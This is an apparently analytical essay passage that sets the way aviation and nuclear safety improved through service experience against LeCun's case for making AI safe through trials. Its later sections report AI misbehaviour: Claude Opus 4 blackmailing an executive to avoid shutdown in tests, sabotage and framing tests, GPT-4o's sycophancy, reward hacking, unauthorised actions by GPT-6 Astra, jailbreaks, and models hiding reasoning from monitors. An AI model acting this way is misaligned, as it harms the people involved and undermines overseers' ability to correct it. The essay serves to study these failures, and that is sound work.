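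The tests that supply the 0.0001 have a weakness too, because a test is informative only if it matches real use in every way that affects the result, and nobody can be sure of having thought of them all. Engineers who fire birds into engines use freshly killed ones because thawed birds lose moisture, but they still argue about which species to use, how many, and how fast to fire them. De Havilland's fatigue test on the Comet misled its engineers because it differed from real use in a way that none of them had noticed.

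For most purposes these gaps don't matter much. The historian Edward Constant, whom Downer quotes, observes that "most of our stuff works most of the time." But even a small mistake about what the test represents would undermine a claim of one failure in a billion hours. Downer concludes that nobody should be able to predict a new airliner's reliability that precisely, and that designers shouldn't be able to build one that reliable, because they depend on the same tests. The aviation paradox is that regulators have nonetheless approved one type after another on such predictions, and the aircraft have mostly turned out as reliable as promised.

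### Downer's answer

Downer argues that regulators rely much less on tests and multiplication than their documents imply. In practice, they look at how earlier aircraft have performed, satisfy themselves that the proposed changes will do no harm, and expect the new aircraft to perform about as well as the old ones. An army learns how reliable its rifles are in much the same way, by counting how often they fail.

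This depends on service experience, especially with the rare combinations of events that no tester thought of and that occur only over millions of hours in the air. It also depends on design stability, the industry's habit of changing aircraft so little that old experience still applies. To improve on the old aircraft rather than merely match them, the industry also needs what Constant calls recursive practice, which means investigating each failure and applying the lesson to the design. Boeing, for example, collects such lessons in a volume called *Design Objectives and Criteria*, which its engineers consult when they start planning a new jet.

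None of these is much use alone, because the lessons are specific. One might be about how metal fatigues around a certain arrangement of rivets, given a certain manufacturing flaw and years of damp, salty air. If the next aircraft has different rivets, or none, the lesson helps little. And a design that never changes but seldom flies will produce few lessons.

Keeping airliner designs stable can mean forgoing or delaying improvements. Airliners might burn less fuel if they were shaped like the B-2 bomber, whose wings and body form one surface, but manufacturers have kept to a tube and two wings for about seventy years. Electronic flight controls and composite materials promised airlines large savings, but military aircraft used both for decades before manufacturers put them into airliners. Air forces accept far more risk than airlines do, so Downer regards military flying as an unofficial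 test programme for civil aviation.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) gives more credit to formal rules, attributing much of aviation's safety to its certification standards, and proposes that regulators set numerical failure limits for AI in the same spirit. It points out that no commercial crash on record was caused by a failure of software certified under DO-178, the industry's software standard. The record is impressive, but most of this software has flown in aircraft that closely resembled their predecessors, so it's hard to say how much credit the standard deserves.

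The Boeing 787 helps to separate the two explanations. Its large lithium-ion batteries were new to airliners, so Boeing estimated their reliability mainly from tests and analysis. It calculated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. In January 2013, two failed within ten days of each other, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. Nobody died, and regulators grounded the 787 for about three months. The formal process had been as rigorous for the batteries as for the rest of the aircraft, but the prediction was badly wrong for a part with hardly any relevant service record, as Downer would expect.

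A harder objection for Downer is that crashes became rarer partly because each generation of aircraft brought new technology, as Airbus argues in *Hull Losses*. But design stability, as Downer means it, still allows manufacturers to change a few things at a time, preferably things already proven elsewhere.

That reply is reasonable but a little too flexible. Downer treats the move to composites as a cautious step, while acknowledging research in which many aviation engineers described it as radical. If we call a change cautious whenever it works and radical whenever it fails, no evidence could count against the theory. The fair test is an aircraft that everyone agreed was radical before it flew.

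### Concorde

Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. It needed a triangular wing, alloys that could withstand the heat of air friction, and a nose that tilted down so the pilots could see the runway. It cruised at up to 60,000 feet, far above other airliners. Much of what the industry had learned from slower jets therefore didn't apply, and only 14 Concordes entered service for it to learn from.

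On 25 July 2000 an Air France Concorde taking off from Paris ran over a strip of metal that had fallen from another aircraft five minutes earlier. The strip cut open a tyre, and a heavy piece of rubber struck the underside of the wing. According to FAA's *Air France Flight 4590, F-BTSC*, the impact probably dented the skin of a completely full fuel tank inwards without piercing it, and because liquid fuel barely compresses, the pressure burst another part of the skin outwards. The escaping fuel caught fire and the aircraft crashed into a hotel, killing all 109 people on board and four on the ground.

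This was Concorde's only fatal crash. Concorde flew so little that one crash put its accident rate far above the average for jets, though people sometimes cite one crash in 27 years as a good record. Sources disagree about how many flights it made. Downer says about 50,000. Swanson (2004), in *Concorde History*, gives the same number as a British Airways estimate, so it may leave out Air France. Boeing's accident summary of June 2002 gives Concorde a rate of 12.02 destroyed aircraft per million departures, which implies about 83,000 departures by the end of 2001. The average for all jets was 1.72, so Concorde's rate was seven times the average by Boeing's count and nearly twelve times by Downer's.

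Downer takes this as proof that Concorde was about ten times less reliable than ordinary jets, but a single crash can't show that. An aircraft as safe as the average jet would have had about a 13% chance of at least one such loss in 83,000 flights, so Concorde may just have been unlucky.

The history of Concorde's tyres is better evidence. The accident report by the French investigation agency, BEA (2022), lists 57 earlier cases of burst or deflated tyres, roughly one for every 1,500 flights by Boeing's count. In six incidents, debris punctured a fuel tank. The worst happened at Washington in June 1979, when two tyres failed on take-off, pieces of wheel and rubber holed three tanks, and fuel leaked at four kilograms a second. The crew landed safely 24 minutes later.

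Engineers did learn from that escape. The manufacturer, Aérospatiale, found that burst tyres were both more likely and more dangerous than anyone had assumed when regulators approved the aircraft. Concorde got stronger wheels and tyres, a warning system for low tyre pressure and an inspection before each take-off. Based on 1980 tests of what would happen if debris went straight through the wing, engineers decided that the underside needed no extra protection. The changes worked against the danger they were meant for, but the tank that burst in 2000 failed in a way that investigators had never seen on a civil aircraft.

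So Concorde had recursive practice but little service experience to learn from. The BEA investigators wrote that experience with the aircraft was "particularly limited", although Concorde was complex and ageing, and some of its systems malfunctioned more often than those of other aircraft. Airlines put Concorde back into service in late 2001, with flexible linings in the tanks and a new type of tyre, and retired it two years later. Nobody can say whether more flying would have exposed the weakness in a milder form first, but a large fleet of similar aircraft would have had many more chances to expose it.

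### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 first flew in 1967, and the MAX, its fourth generation, entered service fifty years later. No airliner's designers had a longer family history to draw on. The Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes still killed 346 people, and the FAA grounded the fleet for 20 months.

The fault lay in a change that Boeing had presented as minor. The MAX had bigger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to bring the nose back down. This made the MAX handle like earlier 737s, so that pilots could switch to it without expensive simulator training. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, even though the aircraft had two. During development Boeing let the software move the tail about four times as far as first planned, and some of the FAA officials responsible for the aircraft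 didn't know. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds, so it did not design MCAS to the standard for systems whose failure can destroy an aircraft. The pilots' manuals did not describe the system.

Boeing sold the MAX partly on its design stability, which gave the company a reason to play down the part of the design that had changed. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer notes that regulators can demand more scrutiny for new designs than for "light modifications", but can never perfectly define what counts as one. Someone has to decide, often at the manufacturer and with a great deal of money at stake. Downer thinks aviation's safety record depends on people who will make that judgement honestly even when it is against their interests, and that no regulator can fully enforce this.

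He distinguishes avoidable faults like the MAX's from what he calls "rational accidents", in which engineers had good reasons for a belief that turned out to be false. The Comet crashes were closer to rational accidents. Avoidable faults worry him more, because they suggest that a company is losing its good habits. He wrote the essay after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in January 2024, apparently because nobody had fitted the bolts.

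The MAX also complicates the software record that Levy and Perl cite. Its crashes don't count as software failures because MCAS did what Boeing had specified. But the specification was wrong, and certification can miss such errors.

After the first 737 MAX crash, at Lion Air, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a repair, yet the agency did not ground it, so ignorance was only part of the problem. By Boeing's figures, the MAX had 0.27 fatal hull losses per million departures through the end of 2025, compared with 0.08 for the previous generation of 737. Both MAX losses came before the later grounding, so the rate will keep falling if the repaired aircraft keep flying safely.

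### Nuclear reactors

Reactors look like good candidates for aviation's method, except that there are very few of them. They are complicated, a failure can be disastrous, and a government agency approves each design in advance using the same combination of tests and multiplication. But the world had only about 400 working power reactors in 2011, whereas Boeing counts more than 30,000 commercial jets today. Downer calculates that even if all 400 had run since the start of the nuclear age without an accident, their record would be about ten times too short to demonstrate the reliability that US regulators require.

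Reactors also differ much more than airliners do. Some use ordinary water under pressure, and others use boiling water, heavy water or gas. Each type has gone through several generations, and builders adapt individual plants to local earthquake and flood risks. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts in other countries said their own reactors were too different for much to be learned from the accidents. Downer points out that if accidents at other plants are irrelevant, so are the years those plants ran without one.

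The existing record is worse than the official predictions. Downer cites estimates ranging from one serious meltdown per 1,300 reactor-years to one per 3,600, depending partly on whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three.

The nuclear industry has learned a great deal from smaller events. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and share reports of near misses, and unplanned shutdowns became much rarer. Nuclear power has also killed far fewer people than coal for the same amount of electricity. Downer's claim still holds, because it is mainly about knowledge. Reactors may well be very safe, but nobody can know this in the way that airlines know it about an established jet.

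France came closest to aviation's approach by building most of its reactors to a few standard designs. Its engineers can apply what they learn at one plant to many others, but those plants can also share a hidden fault. In late 2021 the state power company EDF found cracks in emergency cooling pipes at one plant, and the following year about a dozen of its reactors were shut for checks and repairs. Airlines took the same risk with the A320, where one software release affected thousands of aircraft.

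Since the chance of a meltdown can't be known precisely, Downer wants governments to pay more attention to how bad one could be. American officials studied this in 1957. A 1975 study calculated that major accidents were too improbable to be worth planning for, and official interest in their consequences faded. When Fukushima happened, the US regulator's fallout models extended only 50 miles from a plant.

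### Airships and leaded petrol

Aviation proves that people can make a complicated and dangerous machine extremely safe without a complete theory of how to do it. LeCun is right about this, and Downer agrees. But the lack of a theory is also the reason to doubt that the success will transfer to other technologies. If a general theory of safety had made jets reliable, engineers could now apply it to reactors or AI. Instead they have thousands of particular lessons about one kind of aircraft. Downer thinks that anyone with a fundamentally different design "would have to start almost from the beginning."

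LeCun could accept that and reply that AI developers will start from the beginning too, as Whittle did. He would then need a reason to think they will end up with a safe technology, as the aircraft makers did. Part of his case is historical. In a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, he reminded the audience that Socrates had opposed writing, that the Catholic Church had opposed the printing press, and that people had once feared train passengers wouldn't be able to breathe at 50 kilometres an hour.

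LeCun's list suffers from survivorship bias, the mistake of studying only the cases that passed some filter. The filter here is hindsight, since the list includes only fears that turned out to be wrong. Someone could just as easily list fears that turned out to be right, such as those about airships and leaded petrol. Engineers refined airships for decades, but the R101 crash killed 48 people in 1930 and ended Britain's programme, and the Hindenburg fire killed 36 in 1937 and ended the airship's use as a passenger aircraft. In 1924, five workers making the lead additive for petrol died at a New Jersey refinery, and doctors warned that the exhaust would poison the public. Companies kept selling leaded petrol anyway, and the last country to stop, Algeria, did so only in 2021.

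The turbojet argument is better than the list of foolish fears, but it still relies on an example chosen after we knew it had succeeded. In 1925 an airship designer could have told the same story about prototypes, trials and patient repairs.

The best reply on LeCun's side is that most widely used technologies became safer over time. American road deaths fell from about 24 per 100 million miles driven in 1921 to about 1.3 in 2023. Steam boilers, lifts and anaesthetics also became safer. These examples compare each technology with its own earlier record, so the argument doesn't depend on picking technologies that were always harmless. Airships arguably support LeCun too, because people stopped building them after seeing that they were dangerous, as he says people do.

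This is a good reply, and it makes steady improvement a sensible default for the ordinary faults of any new technology, including AI, but it is weaker as a guarantee. People abandon some technologies before they can become safer with use, so looking only at widely used ones leaves out some of the failures. Leaded petrol shows that the process can also fail for decades. Its harm was slow and spread thinly over millions of people, it left no wreckage for investigators to reconstruct, and the companies that sold it had a financial motive to doubt the evidence. The historical record also can't include a technology that killed everyone, however long that record gets, because nobody would be left to write it.

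### What the learning loop needs

Some of the conditions behind aviation's success are so easy to overlook that Downer hardly discusses them. One is that hazards such as metal fatigue don't adapt to exploit gaps in the certification rules. Levy and Perl note that aviation's methods for tolerating faults treat failures as random events rather than deliberate attacks. Boeing's accident rates for 2001 accordingly exclude the four airliners hijacked on 11 September, in which 265 people on board died. Another condition is that even the worst crash leaves investigators, manufacturers and other airlines able to learn from it.

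Engineers can expect to repeat aviation's success with another technology if:

1. They have a working design and change it slowly enough for old experience to apply.
2. Many similar copies run for a long time in ordinary use.
3. Failures are noticeable and leave enough evidence for investigators to find the cause.
4. Somebody has the power to order repairs to every copy, and to stop people using the technology until the repairs are complete.
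5. Tests are representative enough of real use that only rare faults get past them.
6. There is no adversarial optimization, meaning that nothing is searching for behaviour that defeats the tests.
7. Failures are bounded, so that people survive the worst of them and can try again.

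## Has AI's equivalent of the jet engine been invented yet?

LeCun's case for waiting depends on nobody yet having a design for AI that could do large-scale harm. He compares the present to 1920 or 1930, and the history of those years gives some idea of how much engineers could know about jet engines before anyone ran one.

### Jet engines on paper

The basic idea was already old. Charles Parsons's 1884 patent for the steam turbine also described compressing air, heating it in a furnace and passing it through a turbine. In 1921 the French engineer Maxime Guillaume applied for a patent on a jet engine for aircraft, and France granted it the next year. He had the right idea but never built the engine, according to Science Focus' *Who really invented the jet engine?* It probably would not have run, because compressors of the time wasted too much energy.

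A. A. Griffith, who later advised the Air Ministry against Whittle's engine, worked on that problem in *An Aerodynamic Theory of Turbine Design* (1926). It gave formulas for shaping the blades. Griffith believed compressors and turbines could both be more than 90% efficient. A gas turbine needed efficiencies like that to compete with a piston engine on fuel consumption.

Whittle filed his patent on 16 January 1930. His drawing, reproduced in *The First Patent*, shows a compressor, a ring of combustion chambers and a turbine on the same shaft as the compressor, which is roughly how small gas turbines still look. Of LeCun's two dates for the analogy, 1920 therefore works better than 1930, because Whittle had designed a turbojet by 1930, though he didn't run one until 1937.

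An engineer who worried about safety could have learned a fair amount from that drawing. The turbine blades would spin very fast in burning gas, and makers of steam turbines already knew that blades crack and discs burst. Griffith's theory gave reasons to expect trouble if the air stopped flowing smoothly over the compressor blades. The engineer could also have seen that a bird might be sucked into the open front of the engine.

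Nobody could have worked out from a drawing that fuel would collect at the bottom of Whittle's combustion chamber and make the engine race, or that a temperature probe behind a turbine would crack its blades. As LeCun says, engineers had to run engines to find such faults and their remedies. They could name the main dangers without running an engine, though, and metallurgists could at least have used that list to decide what to work on.

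### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun told TIME in 2023 that language models were an "off-ramp" from the road to truly intelligent machines. If he is right, making language models safer may teach developers as little about the dangerous kind of AI as making piston engines safer taught engineers about turbine blades.

His reasons are technical. In the 2026 conversation with Manyika, LeCun says text is unusually easy to predict because a language has a finite number of words, so a model can give each one a probability of coming next. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video, because there are far too many. Researchers have tried cutting images into small squares and treating them like words, but he says this doesn't work that well. Yet most of what a child or an animal learns about the world comes from watching it. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026)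 reports that he argued in Paris in July 2026 that a four-year-old has learned more about the world this way than the biggest chatbot has from all the text online.

LeCun also thinks language models can't plan properly. To plan, a machine needs a world model, which predicts how a possible action would change the present state of the world. The machine can then compare many sequences of actions before it carries one out. "There's no search in a pure LLM," he says, because a large language model just produces one word after another. Developers can train it to answer common questions well, but people can always ask something its training did not cover, and then it may talk nonsense.

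That last point is hard to reconcile with what he told an audience in Seoul in October, according to 박, which was that developers can fine-tune language models so that they don't give dangerous answers. If fine-tuning always leaves unusual questions uncovered, as he told Manyika, it will leave some dangerous ones uncovered too.

### Guardrails by construction

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One neural network, the encoder, turns an observation such as a video clip into a representation, a list of numbers that leaves out unpredictable details. Another network, the predictor, forecasts the next representation. Physicists do something similar when they predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without tracking individual molecules. Developers train both networks together, and the hard part is preventing "collapse", in which the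 encoder gives the same output for everything, so the predictor is always right but the system has learned nothing.

A machine with such a predictor can plan. Write s for the representation of the world at one moment and a for an action. The predictor P estimates the next state:

s(t+1) = P(s(t), a(t))

The developer supplies a cost C, which is low when the final state is close to the goal, and the machine searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest cost. The search can also include a guardrail, a condition G that every predicted state along the way must meet. Suppose a household robot has to carry a pan of boiling water to the sink. The cost falls as the pan gets closer to the sink, but the guardrail rules out any plan in which the pan passes near a child, so the robot must take a longer route or wait.

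This is why LeCun calls the design safe by construction. He told TIME that developers would hard-wire the objectives, so that the system "cannot produce an output that does not abide by the guardrails". Training a language model to refuse a request only makes a bad answer less likely. He admitted that somebody would have to design the guardrails, but thought this was easier than people claimed, because it resembles writing laws for people.

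However, the guarantee covers only what the machine predicts. If the machine doesn't predict that the child will run across the kitchen, the plan passes the check and the child may be scalded. Developers also have to define "near a child", or something much vaguer such as "harm", using a representation that the machine has learned for itself. The encoder is meant to discard details, and a guardrail can't protect anything that depends on a discarded detail. Even if a guardrail is well written, a powerful search might find plans that satisfy its wording but defeat its purpose.

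The proposal also weakens LeCun's claim that it is too early to ask. In the TIME interview he said engineers had not begun to solve the safety problem because they had no good design for a superintelligent system, but he then explained how to make one safe. He could fairly reply that he was only sketching an architecture and that developers would correct the guardrails through trials. But he would then be conceding that some useful safety work can start on paper, which is much of what his critics were asking for in 2023.

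His company, AMI Labs, is trying to build world models of this kind. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts the company's funding at $1.03 billion.

### Twenty-seven hours

Meanwhile large language models, the supposed off-ramp, have improved a great deal. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's time horizon. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person five hours, though the model may finish them much sooner.

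In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in METR's estimates of human working time could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the latest figure of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes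 to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The technology writer Ramez Naam objects that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares horizons extrapolated from METR's work with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a serious objection to forecasts based on the METR chart. It gives less support to the idea that language models are a dead end, since Naam himself calls their real-world abilities impressive.

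AI has also been solving famous problems in mathematics. In May AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, in September OpenAI released a proof of the Navier-Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, and in October it released solutions to hundreds more open questions (De Toffoli and Duede, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. The proof consists of 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). The next day, independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that every step was valid (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just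 solved math's most famous problem*).

Alpöge guided Claude's work for months, and Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, doubts that current AI could have managed without him. De Toffoli and Duede complain that the AI proofs give people no insight. Both points matter to mathematicians, but neither makes the systems less capable. If anything, a correct result that nobody understands should worry people who have to check an AI's work in fields without a proof checker like Lean.

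### Maths, software and housework

LeCun told Manyika that these successes came about because a computer can run a program or check a proof, so the system can rate its own work and learn from the score. In Seoul he said that outside mathematics and software, AI only replays knowledge that people have accumulated.

Yudkowsky agrees about the mechanism but draws the opposite conclusion. In remarks quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he says the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Some of METR's evidence favours LeCun. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. It also reports that the models were worse than people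 at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to research may be hard to automate too, because the choice is hard to test. Still, software is a very large exception, because hacking and much of AI research consist mostly of software work.

LeCun's criticism of the "pure LLM" has a similar gap. He says systems that produce many candidate answers and pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs", though he considers this method a very primitive kind of search. Today's agents also run code, check the result and try again. So developers may be able to reach a dangerous design by adding parts to a language model, without replacing it.

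In June 2026 Rob Bensinger, who has long worked at Yudkowsky's institute, asked LeCun what observation would change his mind. LeCun's remarks since then suggest he would want to see competence in the physical world. In Seoul he granted that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, but said that robots still struggle with chores a ten-year-old can do without training (金融界). After the Riemann proof, Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, wrote that superintelligence was arriving. LeCun replied that an AI that still can't drive is "une drôle de superintelligence", a funny sort of superintelligence (Imperatrice, 2026, *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*).

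These are reasonable tests of whether a machine has the intelligence of a person or an animal, but poor tests of whether it is dangerous. LeCun has been consistent about them, and made the same point with his house cat example in 2024. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July didn't need physical skills such as loading a dishwasher. LeCun's best answer would be that taking power from humanity is much harder than breaking into a company, and that a system with a weak grasp of physical cause and effect would fail at it. That may be true of today's models, but an AI could also act through people it persuades or pays, who understand the physical world well enough.

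### If the engine exists, and if it doesn't

This evidence makes it hard to argue that there is nothing yet to make safe. Language-model agents may not be the final design, but they already work, and they have failed in ways that engineers can study. If they are AI's equivalent of the jet engine, then by LeCun's own argument it is time for safety engineering, and his case against a ban depends entirely on making AI safe through trials and repairs.

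If LeCun is right that AI's equivalent of the jet engine has not been invented yet, the delay is only partly reassuring. Twenty-two years passed between Whittle's patent and the first jet passengers, but AI developers may have less time after someone finds the right design, partly because existing AI can help build its successor. Newsroom America mentions another METR study, from November, which suggested that AI might already be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

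The successor would also be better than a language model at planning and at acting in the physical world, since those are the abilities LeCun wants to add. It would plan in an abstract space instead of in words, which could make its plans harder for people to read. By Downer's reasoning about design stability, the more it differed from today's models, the less developers could rely on what they had learned from those models.

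## Does AI have a learning loop like aviation's?

AI developers already release systems in stages and repair the faults that turn up. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, so that it could look for misuse before releasing each larger version. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about six months testing and adjusting it before release. This is close to the sequence LeCun describes.

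### A billion users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, praised bad ideas and encouraged people in their anger. Complaints spread quickly, and on 28 April OpenAI started restoring the previous version. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its automated tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

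The repair resembles the A320 recall, in which airlines also went back to an earlier version of the software that had a good record. It was easier for OpenAI because it controls the computers that run ChatGPT and didn't need mechanics to install the change.

AI also collects service experience much faster than aviation. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap*. If each spent only ten minutes a week with a model, they would accumulate 200 million hours a week, and in ten weeks they would match all the hours that commercial jets have flown since 1959.

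But most of those hours are ordinary conversation, which reveals little about what an agent will do overnight with access to a company's network. Many failures are also hard to notice. Everyone on board knows when an aircraft drops, but a person who gets confident, wrong medical advice may never connect it with what happens later.

Developers can't recall every model either. Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who downloads them can run the model privately. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that developers can't patch weaknesses in such a model because they no longer host it, and that users can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

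### How Anthropic dealt with blackmail

The GPT-4o repair restored an old version, but Anthropic has described a harder case in which it had no good version to go back to. In 2025 it tested models from several developers in fictional ethical dilemmas. In one, a model handling a company's email learned that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

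In *Teaching Claude Why*, a longer account of the same work, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) consider whether Claude's training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. They conclude that the main problem was a gap in the safety training, nearly all of which was ordinary chat. The blackmail test gave the model tools, such as the ability to send email, and left it to act alone. In a situation that the safety training didn't cover, Claude seemed to fall back on what it had read about AI before that training, including science fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

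The team then tried several kinds of extra training on Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved in three tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 3% |
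| Nearly three times as much of that material | about 1% |
| A much smaller set of chats advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same kind of chats without a final rewriting step | 19% |

In the rewriting step, Claude revised each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's published statement of how Claude should behave and why. Almost all the benefit of the advice chats depended on this step. The chats contained about 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 85 million in the largest set of temptations. Nobody in the chats asked the AI to act on its own.

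Training on the advice chats also gave better results on a broader automated assessment of situations unlike those in the chats. Training on close copies of the test did not help there. Anthropic had learned this from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that it trained on such copies. The model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5. The Comet's unusually tough test section misled de Havilland's engineers in a similar way.

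Anthropic reports that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have scored perfectly on the blackmail test. This is a real gain, and it came from the kind of patient diagnosis LeCun has in mind. But these scores are weaker evidence about newer models than the experiments are about Sonnet 4. Anthropic published the blackmail scenario after finishing Sonnet 4's initial training, so only later models could have read about it. Kutasov and colleagues also acknowledge that their audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic.

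### Thirty minutes per trial

In August 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an attempt to automate much of this work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to repair ten faults in small open models made by other companies. The faults included deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards.

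Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a short paper proposing a training method, and submitted its code to an AI monitor for approval. It then trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their scores and code before trying again. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

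The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour a method had closed:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

Each fault had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers together and then takes a root. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would therefore score zero overall, although its ordinary average would be 60%. This stopped the agents from scoring well by mastering one test and ignoring the rest.

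The best methods closed 82% of the gap for deception. Their results ranged from 26% for flattery to 96% for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. The researchers hid one test per fault from the agents, and the top method beat the original model on all ten. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents trained against only one test, the improvement did not carry over.

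Beating an unrepaired model is a fairly weak test, but ten out of ten is hard to explain by luck. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents also outperformed the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers. That comparison is less convincing, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, using some 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full safety training, closed 72%. Both figures come from an audit on which Sonnet 5 was directly trying to improve the score, so the result is weaker evidence than the hidden tests.

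Whittle's team needed a month to try ten devices for vaporising fuel. An AI agent can try a repair in half an hour, which gives LeCun's side a good reason to think that AI could become safe faster than aircraft did. But this method works only on faults that somebody already knows how to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that some faults may appear only when an agent works for days, which would make each trial slow and expensive. They worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability.

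### Is a better model a safer model?

AISI, which is outside the AI companies, has measured one improvement from one generation of systems to the next. Its experts tried to defeat the safeguards on two leading systems, released six months apart, for one closely guarded category of dangerous request. They needed about 10 minutes for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one. They had also defeated the safeguards on every other system they had tested by then.

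Two systems are too few to show a trend, and AISI found much less progress for other kinds of request and for models with public weights. AISI also compared models' general ability with their resistance to attack in a public competition, and ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The strength of a model's safeguards seemed to depend mostly on how much effort its developer had put into them. This is evidence against LeCun's view that safety comes from building better AI systems, at least where people are trying to misuse them.

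Some later results have been worse. In September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took serious unauthorised actions in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening.

One of those properties is written reasoning. Many models work through a problem in text before they act, and investigators can read that text afterwards, somewhat as air crash investigators listen to a cockpit voice recorder. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team worries about losing this record. His *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. His team is therefore trying to detect misbehaviour from a model's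 internal activity. If that works, internal activity could become a better record than the text, since a model may leave things out of what it writes. For now, investigators' evidence is getting poorer as the systems become more capable.

### New models every few months

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.5 six months later. By October 2026 it had released Opus 5.5. Airbus, by comparison, still builds the A320 family, which entered service in 1988.

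METR estimates that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it roughly triples in six months (2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2). A developer with half a year of experience with one model would be using that experience to judge a successor that can work alone on tasks about three times as long.

LeCun could answer that lessons are easier to reuse in AI than in aviation, because a developer can train the next model on the same examples and run the same tests on it. Anthropic, for example, has applied the methods from its blackmail research to every model it has released since Opus 4.5. AI may therefore need less design stability than aircraft do.

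This is a good point, but the examples have to produce the same effect in the new model, and researchers disagree about how reliably this happens. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

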